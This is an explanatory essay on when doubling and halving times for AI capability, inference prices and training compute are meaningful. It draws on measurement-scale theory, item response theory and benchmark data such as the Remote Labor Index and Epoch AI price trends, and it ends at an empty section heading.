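# When doubling times are meaningful for AI capability measures

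## What a scale must have before a doubling means anything

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to reach twice its value. If the quantity grows at a constant proportional rate g, its doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Savings that grow continuously at 7% a year, for example, double about every ten years. Engineers have long described progress in computing this way, most famously for the number of transistors on a chip, and researchers now do the same for artificial intelligence (AI). They give doubling times for the computing power used to train a model and for the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the minutes a human would need, that an AI agent completes about half the time. Broader claims that AI "capability" doubles every few months may also rely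 on test scores, Elo-style ratings like those of chess players, or composites such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Dollars and minutes have a natural zero, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. For a rating or an index, people choose the zero, the unit or both, so "twice as much" may have no fixed meaning. Even percentages can be hard to interpret, as two results on the Remote Labor Index show.

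That benchmark comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. It consists of 240 freelance projects, from architectural drawings to video animation, each with a client's brief, input files and the work a paid professional delivered. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, attempts each project, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good, judging by what a reasonable client would accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 2.5% for the best agent of October 2025. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 41.3% for that model, which was released on 9 November 2026, about 12.3 months after the first result (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2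 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Quantity | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change | Months per doubling or halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 2.5% | 41.3% | doubled 4.0 times | 3.0 |
| Odds of completion | 0.026 | 0.70 | doubled 4.8 times | 2.6 |
| Projects failed | 97.5% | 58.7% | halved 0.7 times | 16.8 |

The first row divides 41.3 by 2.5, which gives 16.5, or slightly more than four doublings. The second uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The third uses only the probability of failure. All three calculations are correct and describe the same improvement, but one implies that AI is progressing more than five times as fast as another does.

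The two results are not strictly comparable. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a $30 spending cap per project for the early agents. For later models, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports up to 24 hours per project, budgets of $50 to $150, and a second agent that criticises the first agent's work until it improves. Some of the rise may therefore reflect more generous conditions. The starting figure also rests on about six projects, and one more or one fewer success would have changed the first doubling time to 3.2 or 2.9 months, respectively. These ordinary problems of comparison do not explain the gap between three months and seventeen.

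### Scale types and admissible rescalings

The usual terms for this problem come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 classified scales by the information they carry. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) calls his scheme the received view because textbooks across the sciences present it as standard method.

A nominal scale only sorts things into categories, such as alive and dead. An ordinal scale ranks them. On Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, for example, a mineral that scratches another counts as harder, and the numbers from 1 to 10 record only that order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length in centimetres, has equal intervals and a zero that marks the absence of the quantity being measured.

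Each type of scale has its own admissible rescalings, which are the ways to change the numbers without losing any information about what was measured. A ratio scale allows multiplication by a positive constant, x → ax, as in converting centimetres to inches. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, x → ax + b. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order, so Mohs could have numbered his minerals 1, 2, 50, 51 and so on and conveyed the same information.

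This gives a test for claims, which Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes formalized in 1963. A claim is meaningful if no admissible rescaling changes whether it is true. Suppose one place is at 20 °C and another is at 10 °C. The first number is twice the second, but in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36, so "twice as hot" holds only in the Celsius numbering. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and puts the two places at about 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.035. Counting Fahrenheit-sized degrees from absolute zero gives the same ratio.

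Suppes and Zinnes described such cases as meaningless statements, but the psychologist Joel Michell prefers to call them invalid inferences, and Larroulet Philippi agrees with him. The distinction has some practical importance, because a claim can make sense even when the available measurements can't support it. "Twice as hot" makes sense as a claim about temperature, but Celsius readings alone cannot support it. A better theory of capability might likewise give "twice as capable" a meaning one day, even if no present index can justify it.

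Averages have the same problem. Larroulet Philippi compares minerals with Mohs hardness 2, 3 and 4 to a group in which all three have hardness 3, so both groups average 3. Replacing every x with 2 to the power x keeps the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. When scores carry only order, their average depends on which numbers were chosen to represent that order.

### Four changes to a growing series

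Suppose a quantity grows exponentially, so that x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting value and g is the growth rate. Its doubling time is T = ln 2 / g. Whether rescaling the quantity changes T depends on which rescalings the scale allows.

Multiplying every value by a constant a changes the series to a·x₀·e^(gt), but the growth rate g and the doubling time T stay the same. For example, a cost that halves every year in dollars also halves every year in euros if the exchange rate is fixed.

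Now add a constant as well, so that y = ax + b. To reach twice its starting value, y must satisfy a·x₀·e^(gT′) + b = 2(a·x₀ + b), and solving for the new doubling time gives

T′ = (1/g) · ln(2 + b/(a·x₀)).

With b = 0, the doubling time is still T. With a positive b, it is longer than T but shrinks toward it as x grows, because the constant becomes small relative to x. For example, if a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every 12 months, adding 100 to every value gives a series that takes 19 months to double from 200 to 400 and a little under 15 to double again. A different constant would give different figures, so a doubling time on an interval scale depends on the choice of zero.

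Raising every value to a fixed power b has a milder effect. The series becomes x₀^b · e^(bgt), which is still exponential, with doubling time T/b. If the side of a square plot doubles every two years, its area doubles every year. For some quantities, the evidence determines the values only up to such a power. Their scale is called log-interval. On such a scale, it is meaningful to say that growth is exponential or that it became twice as fast after a certain date, because the unknown power divides both doubling times and cancels in their ratio. The doubling time itself is not meaningful, because four months and eight months can describe the same facts under different choices of power.

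On an ordinal scale, the shape of a rising series is arbitrary. The series can be made to follow any other rising curve by relabelling each level with the curve's height at the moment the series reached that level. This preserves the order of the levels, whether the chosen curve shows a straight line, explosive growth or a levelling off. Relabelling also does not change when each level was reached. If one company's best agent reaches a certain level in June and a competitor's reaches the same level in December, the lag is six months under every relabelling.

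The Remote Labor Index is an example, because the share of successes, the odds of success and the share of failures (counted downwards) are order-preserving rescalings of one another. Between the two results above, the Center for AI Safety published one of 15.8% for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Assuming the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took eight months and the rise from there to 41.3% took a little over four, the share of successes doubled about every three months in both periods, which looks like steady exponential growth. The doubling time of the odds shortened somewhat, from 2.8 months to 2.3, while the halving time of failures fell sharply, from 38 months to 8. Whether progress sped up during 2026 therefore depends on which of these quantities is used, and that choice needs a reason.

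Larroulet Philippi doubts that real scales fall neatly into Stevens's categories, which leaves room for claims between "order only" and "true intervals". A researcher may not know that the steps of a scale are equal but still know that no step is three or more times as large as any other. That rules out most relabellings, and a rise of six steps then exceeds a rise of two wherever on the scale they occur. Or the researcher may know that any distortion can only squeeze the upper part of the scale relative to the lower (mathematically, that the admissible changes are concave). A slowdown in the numbers then remains a slowdown under every admissible change, while a speed-up may disappear. Either kind of evidence would support some claims about change of pace on a scale not proven to have equal intervals, but neither would produce a doubling time.

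### Levels that cannot double and increments that can

Exponential growth does not require a scale with a true zero. People often conclude from the Celsius example that it does, and so reject more than they need to.

If an oven reads 10, 11, 13, 17 and 25 °C at successive minutes, its gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees, doubling each time. In Fahrenheit, the readings are 50, 51.8, 55.4, 62.6 and 77, and the gains are 1.8, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.4, which also double each time. The gains double on both scales because subtracting one reading from another cancels the offset between the two zeros, and dividing one gain by another cancels the difference in degree size.

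Exponential growth from a base level c has the form y(t) = c + k·e^(gt). Any change of scale y → ay + b preserves this form and leaves g unchanged. The gain over a period of length τ is k·e^(gt)·(e^(gτ) − 1), which grows by the factor e^(gτ) from one period to the next. On an interval scale, it is therefore meaningful to say that the yearly gain doubles every year, or that growth is exponential in this sense, but not that the level doubled, because c depends on where the scale's zero is placed. On a ratio scale with c equal to zero, levels and gains double in the same time, which may be why people seldom distinguish them.

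The weaker claim, that gains double, needs more data. Two readings are enough to calculate a doubling time on a ratio scale, but on an interval scale they give only one gain, and it takes three equally spaced readings to get one ratio of gains. Differences also magnify measurement error. If each oven reading were uncertain by half a degree, the first gain of one degree would be nearly worthless. A series that rises in a straight line has gains that do not double. Its constant pace is meaningful on an interval scale, but converting that pace into a doubling time requires an assumption of exponential growth that does not come from the series.

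### Odds, the logistic curve and item response theory

Success rates have a ceiling at 100%, so a rate above 50% cannot double. Odds have no ceiling. A success rate of 90% means odds of 9, 99% means odds of 99, and 99.5% means odds of 199. When almost every attempt fails, the odds nearly equal the success rate, so doubling one nearly doubles the other. Near 100%, doubling the odds amounts to halving the failure rate. The first two rows of the table are close together because the agents started with success rates near zero.

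Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero at an even chance. The S-shaped logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts a log-odds value z back into a probability. The probability is 50% at z = 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. Each further unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, but adds fewer percentage points than the last.

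Item response theory applies this curve to tests, using a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from which test-takers succeeded on which items. In the basic version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, z = θ − d. A person whose ability matches an item's difficulty has an even chance of success. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so ability in this model has no true zero.

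In the basic model, e^θ is a quantity that can double. The odds of success are e^(θ − d), which is the test-taker's strength, e^θ, divided by the item's strength, e^d, both of which are positive. A test-taker with twice the strength of another therefore has twice the odds of success on every item in the test. This is a definite claim about the world, so doubling times for e^θ make sense as long as the basic model holds.

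A common extension of the model weakens this. Items often differ in discrimination, which is how sharply success rises with ability, so the extended model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a discrimination a for each item: z = a(θ − d). Doubling someone's strength e^θ now multiplies the odds by 2 to the power a, which is 4 on an item with discrimination 2 and about 1.4 on an item with discrimination one half. The unit of ability is also arbitrary now, because halving every ability and difficulty while doubling every discrimination changes no prediction. Halving θ replaces e^θ by its square root. Strength is therefore measured on a log-interval scale, so it is meaningful to say that strength grows at a steady exponential rate, but not how long it takes to double.

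When projects differ in difficulty, the odds of success overall can grow more slowly than the odds on each project. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each project in one half of the set and almost no chance on the rest. It completes 25% overall, which is odds of 1 to 3. If its odds double on every project, its chance on the feasible half rises to two thirds, and it completes 33% overall, which is odds of 1 to 2. The overall odds have grown by only half, although the odds on each project doubled. Under the basic model, then, the 4.8 doublings in the table probably understate how much the odds on individual projects improved. Calculating by how much would require results for each project.

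The logistic curve is an assumption. Statisticians call the curve that converts ability minus difficulty into a probability the link function, and another S-shaped curve, derived from the normal distribution, often fits about as well. If we treat the overall rates on the Remote Labor Index as if they came from a single typical project, the gain from 15.8% to 41.3% is 66% as large as the gain from 2.5% to 15.8% with the logistic curve, and 82% as large with the normal curve. Ratios of gains should be fixed on an interval scale, but here they depend partly on which curve the analyst picked.

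### From the number to the quantity, and from the quantity to capability

A statement such as "AI capability doubled" involves two inferences, either of which can fail without the other. The first is from a recorded number to the quantity it was meant to measure, and the second is from that quantity to capability, or whatever the listener takes capability to be.

An experiment by the Center for AI Safety shows the first requirement failing. Human evaluation is expensive, so the organisation built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the machine's work. It tuned the judge on four earlier models until the judge's acceptance rate, about 3%, matched the human one. On GPT-5.5 the judge then accepted 17.9% of projects where human evaluators accepted 6.25%, and on Claude Opus 4.8 it accepted 18.8% against 8.33%. The judge still put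 the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A percentage looks like a ratio scale whoever produces it, but the judge's ratios were badly wrong. Its acceptance rate rose about sixfold between the earlier group and GPT-5.5, while the human rate did not quite double.

Human evaluation is a firmer basis for counting accepted projects. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement using the majority vote of three evaluators. The count has a true zero, so twelve accepted projects are twice as many as six. But even if the count is exactly right, a doubling may not mean that capability has doubled, because the number of doublings depends on which projects the benchmark's makers happened to collect.

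Even with the same agents, the doubling time for successes depends on how many easy projects are in the set, the halving time for failures depends on how many projects neither agent can do, and the odds depend on both. Treated as counts, the two results are 6 and 99 projects out of 240, so successes double four times, failures halve 0.7 times, and the odds double 4.8 times. If the makers had also included 120 trivial projects that every agent completes, the counts would be 126 and 219 out of 360. Failures would still halve 0.7 times, but successes would double only 0.8 times, and their doubling time would lengthen from 3 months to more than 15. If the makers had instead left out 120 of the projects that neither agent could do, successes would still double four times, but failures would halve 2.4 times and the odds would double 6.5 times.

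Completing zero projects is a true zero for the count, but not for capability. An agent that completes none of these 240 projects may still write working programs or answer examination questions, and Mazeika and colleagues left out whole categories of work, such as anything that involves talking to the client. They also report more than one quantity with a true zero. Besides the automation rate, they report dollars earned, which is the total that professionals charged for the projects the agent completes. The median project cost $200 and the most expensive cost over $10,000, so an agent could double its completed projects without nearly doubling its dollars earned, or the reverse. Both would be valid doublings, so saying that "capability" doubled would leave unclear which quantity was meant.

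Some purposes don't require the second inference. An employer who wants to know what share of such projects an agent can take over needs only the count. But a speaker who reports a doubling without naming the measured quantity has to justify the inference.

### Is there a quantity at all?

*Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online psychometrics textbook, describes Michell's objection to psychological measurement, which is more basic than the choice of zero or curve. Psychometricians, who build and analyse mental tests, assign numbers to abilities and fit models that treat those abilities as quantities. Michell argues that they have not shown that abilities are quantities, and calls the habit of assuming so without testing this "pathological".

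On this account, a quantity's values must be ordered, and they must also add up. For any two values where one is greater, some third value must make up the difference, and sums must behave like sums of lengths. Lengths meet these requirements easily, since one can lay two rods end to end, but nobody can do that with two abilities. Levels of education have a clear order, but secondary school may not exceed primary school by any definite amount. A model that treats ability as a number on a line will produce such amounts whether or not they exist.

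Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered in 2004, and Borsboom returned to the question with Annemarie Zand Scholten in 2008. They argued, in the chapter's summary, that item response theory already provides useful tools for psychological measurement. One can argue for this using conjoint measurement, a theory R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. Luce and Tukey showed that when two factors jointly produce an outcome, the order of the outcomes can be enough to reveal additive structure, without laying objects such as rods end to end. In a test, the factors are the person's ability and the item's easiness, and the outcome is the chance of success.

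The conditions can in principle be checked. One of them, single cancellation, requires that if one item is easier than another for some test-taker, no test-taker finds it harder. Another, double cancellation, involves three test-takers with abilities a₁, a₂ and a₃ and three items with easiness b₁, b₂ and b₃. If a₁ with b₂ does at least as well as a₂ with b₁, and a₂ with b₃ does at least as well as a₃ with b₂, then a₁ with b₃ must do at least as well as a₃ with b₁. This follows if ability and easiness add, because a₂ and b₂ cancel when the first two inequalities are summed. If outcomes violate the pattern beyond what chance explains, ability and easiness do not add on any scale.

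Davison, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, note that Hubert Brogden showed in 1977 that success probabilities from the Rasch model satisfy the conditions. A good fit of that model to real data is therefore indirect evidence of the structure Michell asks for. But Brogden also found that models with differing discriminations do not satisfy the conditions. When one item's curve is steeper than another's, the two curves cross, so the steeper item is the harder one for weak test-takers and the easier one for strong ones, which violates single cancellation. Davison and colleagues report that in direct checks on real test data, the conditions held in some comparisons and failed in others.

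The reply to Michell is therefore strongest for the simplest model, and weakens as the model gains the flexibility to fit uneven items. We have reason to expect uneven items for AI, at least when people and machines share a scale. The Center for AI Safety notes that current agents cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. If those times are a fair guide to difficulty, the order of difficulty differs between people and agents, and the simplest model cannot place both on a single ability scale. The order may be much more consistent across successive agents, which one could test by comparing their results on each project.

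## Prices and training compute at a fixed level of performance

Michell's objection concerns abilities, so an analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing one level of performance and tracking the dollars, arithmetic operations or joules of energy needed to reach it. All three quantities have ratio scales, so their halving times are meaningful. Capability matters only in deciding whether a system reaches the chosen level.

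### Why the order of systems is enough

Suppose that model i scores sᵢ on a test and costs cᵢ(t) to run at date t. The cost of reaching a score s is the cost of the cheapest model that does so:

C(s, t) = min { cᵢ(t) : sᵢ ≥ s }.

Suppose we relabel every score with a function f that keeps higher scores higher. A model reaches the relabelled threshold if f(sᵢ) ≥ f(s), which holds exactly when sᵢ ≥ s. The same models pass and the cheapest of them is the same, so relabelling does not change C(s, t) at any date, or its halving time.

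Progress on the Remote Labor Index had a different rate depending on whether it was measured by successes, odds or failures. The cost of the cheapest agent that completes at least 15% of the projects has only one rate, because the same agents meet that threshold whichever measure is used.

The proof covers only one test and one threshold. Another test may rank the models differently, which relabelling the scores cannot do, and the cost of reaching a higher score may fall faster or more slowly. A halving of cost is not a doubling of capability, because this method holds capability fixed. The score that one dollar buys is measured on the capability scale and has all of that scale's limits.

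### One price series, step by step

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, published a study of this kind in 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. LLMs (large language models) are the systems behind chatbots, and inference means running a trained model. Companies charge for inference by the token, a word or piece of a word, with separate prices for input and output. Epoch AI averaged the two prices, giving the input price three times the weight of the output price.

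The first step is to choose a threshold. Epoch AI used GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which is not far above the 25% that guessing would earn. (It had no score for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and assumed that it did as well as a version from three months later.) The second step is to go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reaches the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model did, which leaves six.

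| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

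The third step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of price, ln(price) = a − g·t. In this fit, g is about 3.7 per year. Since e^3.7 is about 40, the fitted price falls by a factor of about 40 each year. It halves every ln 2 / 3.7 years, or about 68 days. More generally, a quantity that falls by a factor F each year halves every 12 · ln 2 / ln F months.

The last column of the table shows how loosely the line fits. The actual price fell 46-fold in eleven weeks of early 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months. The first and last prices alone give a decline of 26-fold a year instead of 40-fold. Epoch AI preferred the exponential curve because it fitted much better than a steady fall in dollars, but that does not show that the price fell by a steady percentage. The 68-day halving time is meaningful as an average, but the price often did not halve in a given 68-day period.

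### How the rate changes with the threshold

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six benchmarks and many thresholds, keeping every line with at least four models. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The rates in the next table are calculated from Epoch AI's published fitted prices. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Threshold | First model on the line | Models | Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time (months) |
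|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 68% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | March 2023 to October 2024 | 9× | 3.8 |
| MMLU, 86% | GPT-4 | 5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 16× | 3.0 |
| MMLU, 87% | GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | November 2023 to February 2025 | 36× | 2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, 33% | GPT-4 | 6 | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40× | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, 53% | GPT-4o | 4 | May 2024 to December 2024 | 870× | 1.2 |

Raising the MMLU threshold from 86% to 87% more than doubles the factor by which the price falls each year. The higher threshold excludes GPT-4, so the price trend starts eight months later and from a different price.

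The figure of 870 depends on one model. Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold, at $0.12 per million tokens, when the next cheapest model that passed cost $2.19. Scores are not precise enough to establish whether Phi 4 really passed. When Epoch AI compared 33 of its GPQA Diamond results with another evaluator's, the scores differed by 2.9 points on average. Had Phi 4 scored a point lower, two slightly later models, DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, would have replaced it in the price trend, and the decline would have been about 150-fold a year. Using a threshold removes the need for equal intervals, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors in scores near the threshold.

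The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the period covered. When Epoch AI dropped all models from before 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Models reach high performance thresholds later than low thresholds, so the trend lines for high thresholds cover mostly the recent, faster period. These data alone are not enough to separate the effect of a higher threshold from that of a later date.

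### From the price of a token to the cost of a test

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task if newer models use more tokens. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which uses far more tokens. For the other models, it compared six trends in price per token with trends in the cost of running the whole test. The largest gap was between a 400-fold yearly decline in price per token and a 200-fold yearly decline in cost per test.

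Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) included reasoning models and measured the cost of running the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), halving about every five months. On competition mathematics problems modelled on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year, halving every 3.4 months. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the estimated factor was 4.7 a year, but this came from only 13 observations. Its interval of 0.7 to 32 includes values below 1, which would mean that costs rose.

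These declines are much slower than those Epoch AI found. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to pricing whole tests instead of tokens, studying a later period that leaves out the first years of the market, and using nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

Their main estimates do not fully have the protection of the threshold proof. They come from a regression over all scores at once,

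ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where logit(score) is the log-odds of a correct answer and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost. The equation compares models with different scores by assuming that the logarithm of cost rises in a straight line with the log-odds. Another order-preserving rescaling of the score would generally give a different β₂. The equation also assumes that cost falls at the same rate at every score, which their own results contradict. When they fitted separate lines within bands of GPQA Diamond scores, which is closer to a fixed threshold, cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The halving times are 2.4 and 16 months. Since all the bands cover the same twenty months, the later dates of high thresholds cannot explain this gap as easily as they could in Epoch AI's data.

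Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent training methods cause a lasting increase in users' running costs. It argues that the cost of a given capability level falls fast. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of that reply, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. GPT-5.2, on a low-effort setting, reached the same score in December with 5 million, a reduction by a factor of 8.6. The saving in dollars also depends on the price per token, which may be several times higher for one model than for another.

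All of these declines are for a fixed score. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because record scores took larger models and longer reasoning. Both trends can hold at once because matching last year's record gets cheaper even as each new record costs more to reach than the previous one did. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks prices by market segment and reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These figures leave out the improvement that customers received at each price, since an economy model of 2026 is better than one of 2023.

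### What a lower price can reflect

A price includes the seller's profit margin, so increased competition can lower it even if the computation stays the same. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, leaving providers little room for a markup. On the mathematics problems, prices fell 4.7-fold per year for these models and 11.7-fold for all models. On GPQA Diamond the difference was small, with yearly declines of 4.6-fold and 5.3-fold. Margins may explain part of the gap, but the two groups also contain different models, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence of shrinking margins in its own data.

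Hardware also gets cheaper, so Gundlach and colleagues divided the open-weight price declines by 1.43 a year and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms. Dividing by 1.43 assumes that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar increases by 30% a year, which makes a given performance only 23% cheaper. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave a factor of about 3.5, a change well within the confidence intervals.

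A developer can also lower the cost of running a model by spending more on training. It can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, or train a small model for much longer than would be economical if training were the only expense. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in running compute takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. Tadepalli gives this as one reason why prices at a fixed score have fallen much faster than algorithmic improvements alone would have lowered them. Users do pay less, but part of the reduction comes from higher spending on training.

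### Training compute at fixed performance

The same method works for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. In the formula above, cᵢ becomes model i's training compute, and C(s, t) becomes the least compute anyone has used to reach score s by date t. A decline in C(s, t) is usually called algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for much of it.

Hernandez and Brown introduced the approach in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), arguing that researchers should track efficiency at fixed performance as a standard measure. Their threshold was the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the compute needed to match it had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, or by half about every 15 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated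 a halving time of 9 months for image classification, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months in 2024, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The often-quoted figure of about a 3-fold gain a year comes from that result.

More recent estimates for language models are higher and vary more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) sets thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fits a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute so far. At an index score of 20, the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year. At 25 it fell 210-fold, at 45 about 30,000-fold, and at 50 only 2.1-fold. The line for 45 is based on six models released within seven months, and the line for 50 on two models released five weeks apart. The median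 over all thresholds is 16-fold a year, a halving time of about three months. A mean that gives more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted most is 57-fold a year, a halving time of two months.

A commenter objected that the first models to reach some thresholds, such as xAI's Grok 3, had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so later models could easily reach the same thresholds with less. When Scher removed Grok 3 and one other such model, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so these models do not explain the high estimates. The rate given by any single line still depends on how much compute the first model to reach the threshold wasted. Developers also keep the training compute of many leading models secret, so a more efficient first model may be missing from the data.

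A threshold on an index is less reliable than a threshold on one test. The proof relies only on the order of the models, but when an index averages ten benchmarks, that order can depend on how its makers scored and weighted each one, as it did with the averages of Mohs hardness. The models that pass may therefore differ between two reasonable indices.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues used a different composite index and compared a statistical model with direct observation of how fast the training compute needed for a given performance falls. Direct comparisons over short intervals can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the reduction over a year would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold. In a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver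 of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives the 2025 paper's main result as 6-fold a year and its central estimate from direct observation as 10-fold, with individual comparisons ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is also 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Other summaries quote different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3-fold to 60-fold. In October 2026, Tadepalli combined one estimate from inference prices with three from training compute and got a rate of 0.92 a year, which is a 2.5-fold annual decline with a halving time of nine months. His range of 0.42 to 2.02 corresponds to halving times of 20 months to 4 months. Half the weight in this average is on inference prices, so it does not measure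 quite the same thing as Ho's estimate.

### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Some of the dependence on the threshold would remain even with perfect data. If a new method shifts the whole curve of performance against training compute left by some factor, the compute needed for every threshold falls by that factor. If the method also makes the curve steeper, the compute needed falls by a larger factor at higher thresholds, and no single number describes the gain.

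Gundlach and other colleagues found such a case in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with an older network design, the LSTM, and with the transformer, the design behind current language models. According to Ho's summary, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations, near the scale of large recent models in their data, gives a total saving of more than 20,000-fold for modern methods over the LSTM. This is a long extrapolation, since no experiment went beyond 10¹⁸ operations. But if it is even roughly right, most of the measured efficiency gain came from a few changes that save more compute at larger scales, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed little.

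Threshold studies also measure catching up, since someone must reach a level before others can reach it at a lower price or with less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, concludes that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, while advances at the frontier come mainly from more compute. A rapid decline in the compute needed to reach last year's score is therefore weak evidence about how fast the best score would rise if compute stayed fixed.

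The definition of training compute can also change the result. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, came close to the performance of the larger model BERT with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% excludes BERT's own training, even though DistilBERT learned from BERT. It is the relevant figure for a group that already has access to BERT, but it is far too low for a group that would have to train BERT first.

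### Cheaper scores and cheaper work

A developer who trains a small model on material resembling a benchmark can raise its score without making it equally useful elsewhere. The price of reaching the threshold score then falls, though the price of doing the corresponding work may not. The threshold proof does not apply here, because the test and the work rank models differently. Epoch AI thinks this kind of overfitting, deliberate or accidental, has become more common since 2024, which is also when the price declines it measured were fastest.

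The size of the effect is unclear. Ho expects it to make the measured rates only a little too high, because models that improve on benchmarks also improve to some extent on other tasks. A better check would be to track the cost of an agent that completes a fixed share of paid work, such as at least 15% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Human evaluators would have to judge each new low-cost agent and record its actual cost, since the published budgets are only upper limits.

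## Capability expressed as an equivalent number of parameters or amount of compute

Some measures fix a level of performance and track the input needed to reach it. Researchers can also use this relation between input and performance to rate a system, by reporting how much of an input a reference system would need to match its result. This gives them a countable unit, as horsepower did for engineers rating steam engines. METR's time horizon uses minutes of human working time, and other measures use parameters, training compute or hours on a chip.

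Let f(N) be the score that the reference system reaches with N units of input, and suppose that more input always gives a higher score. A system with score S then has the equivalent input

N̂ = f⁻¹(S).

Relabelling the scores doesn't change N̂, just as it doesn't change the cost at a fixed threshold. N̂ also has a true zero and a familiar unit, even if the score has neither.

The choice of reference system can change the doubling time. If a second system needs three times as much input as the first to reach every score, all equivalents triple and doubling times stay the same. But if the second system makes better use of extra input, a 100-fold rise in equivalent input on the first may be only a 10-fold rise on the second, which makes the doubling time twice as long. When equivalents on one system are a power of those on another, as in this case, and there is no reason to prefer either system,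 equivalent input has only a log-interval scale.

### Capability density

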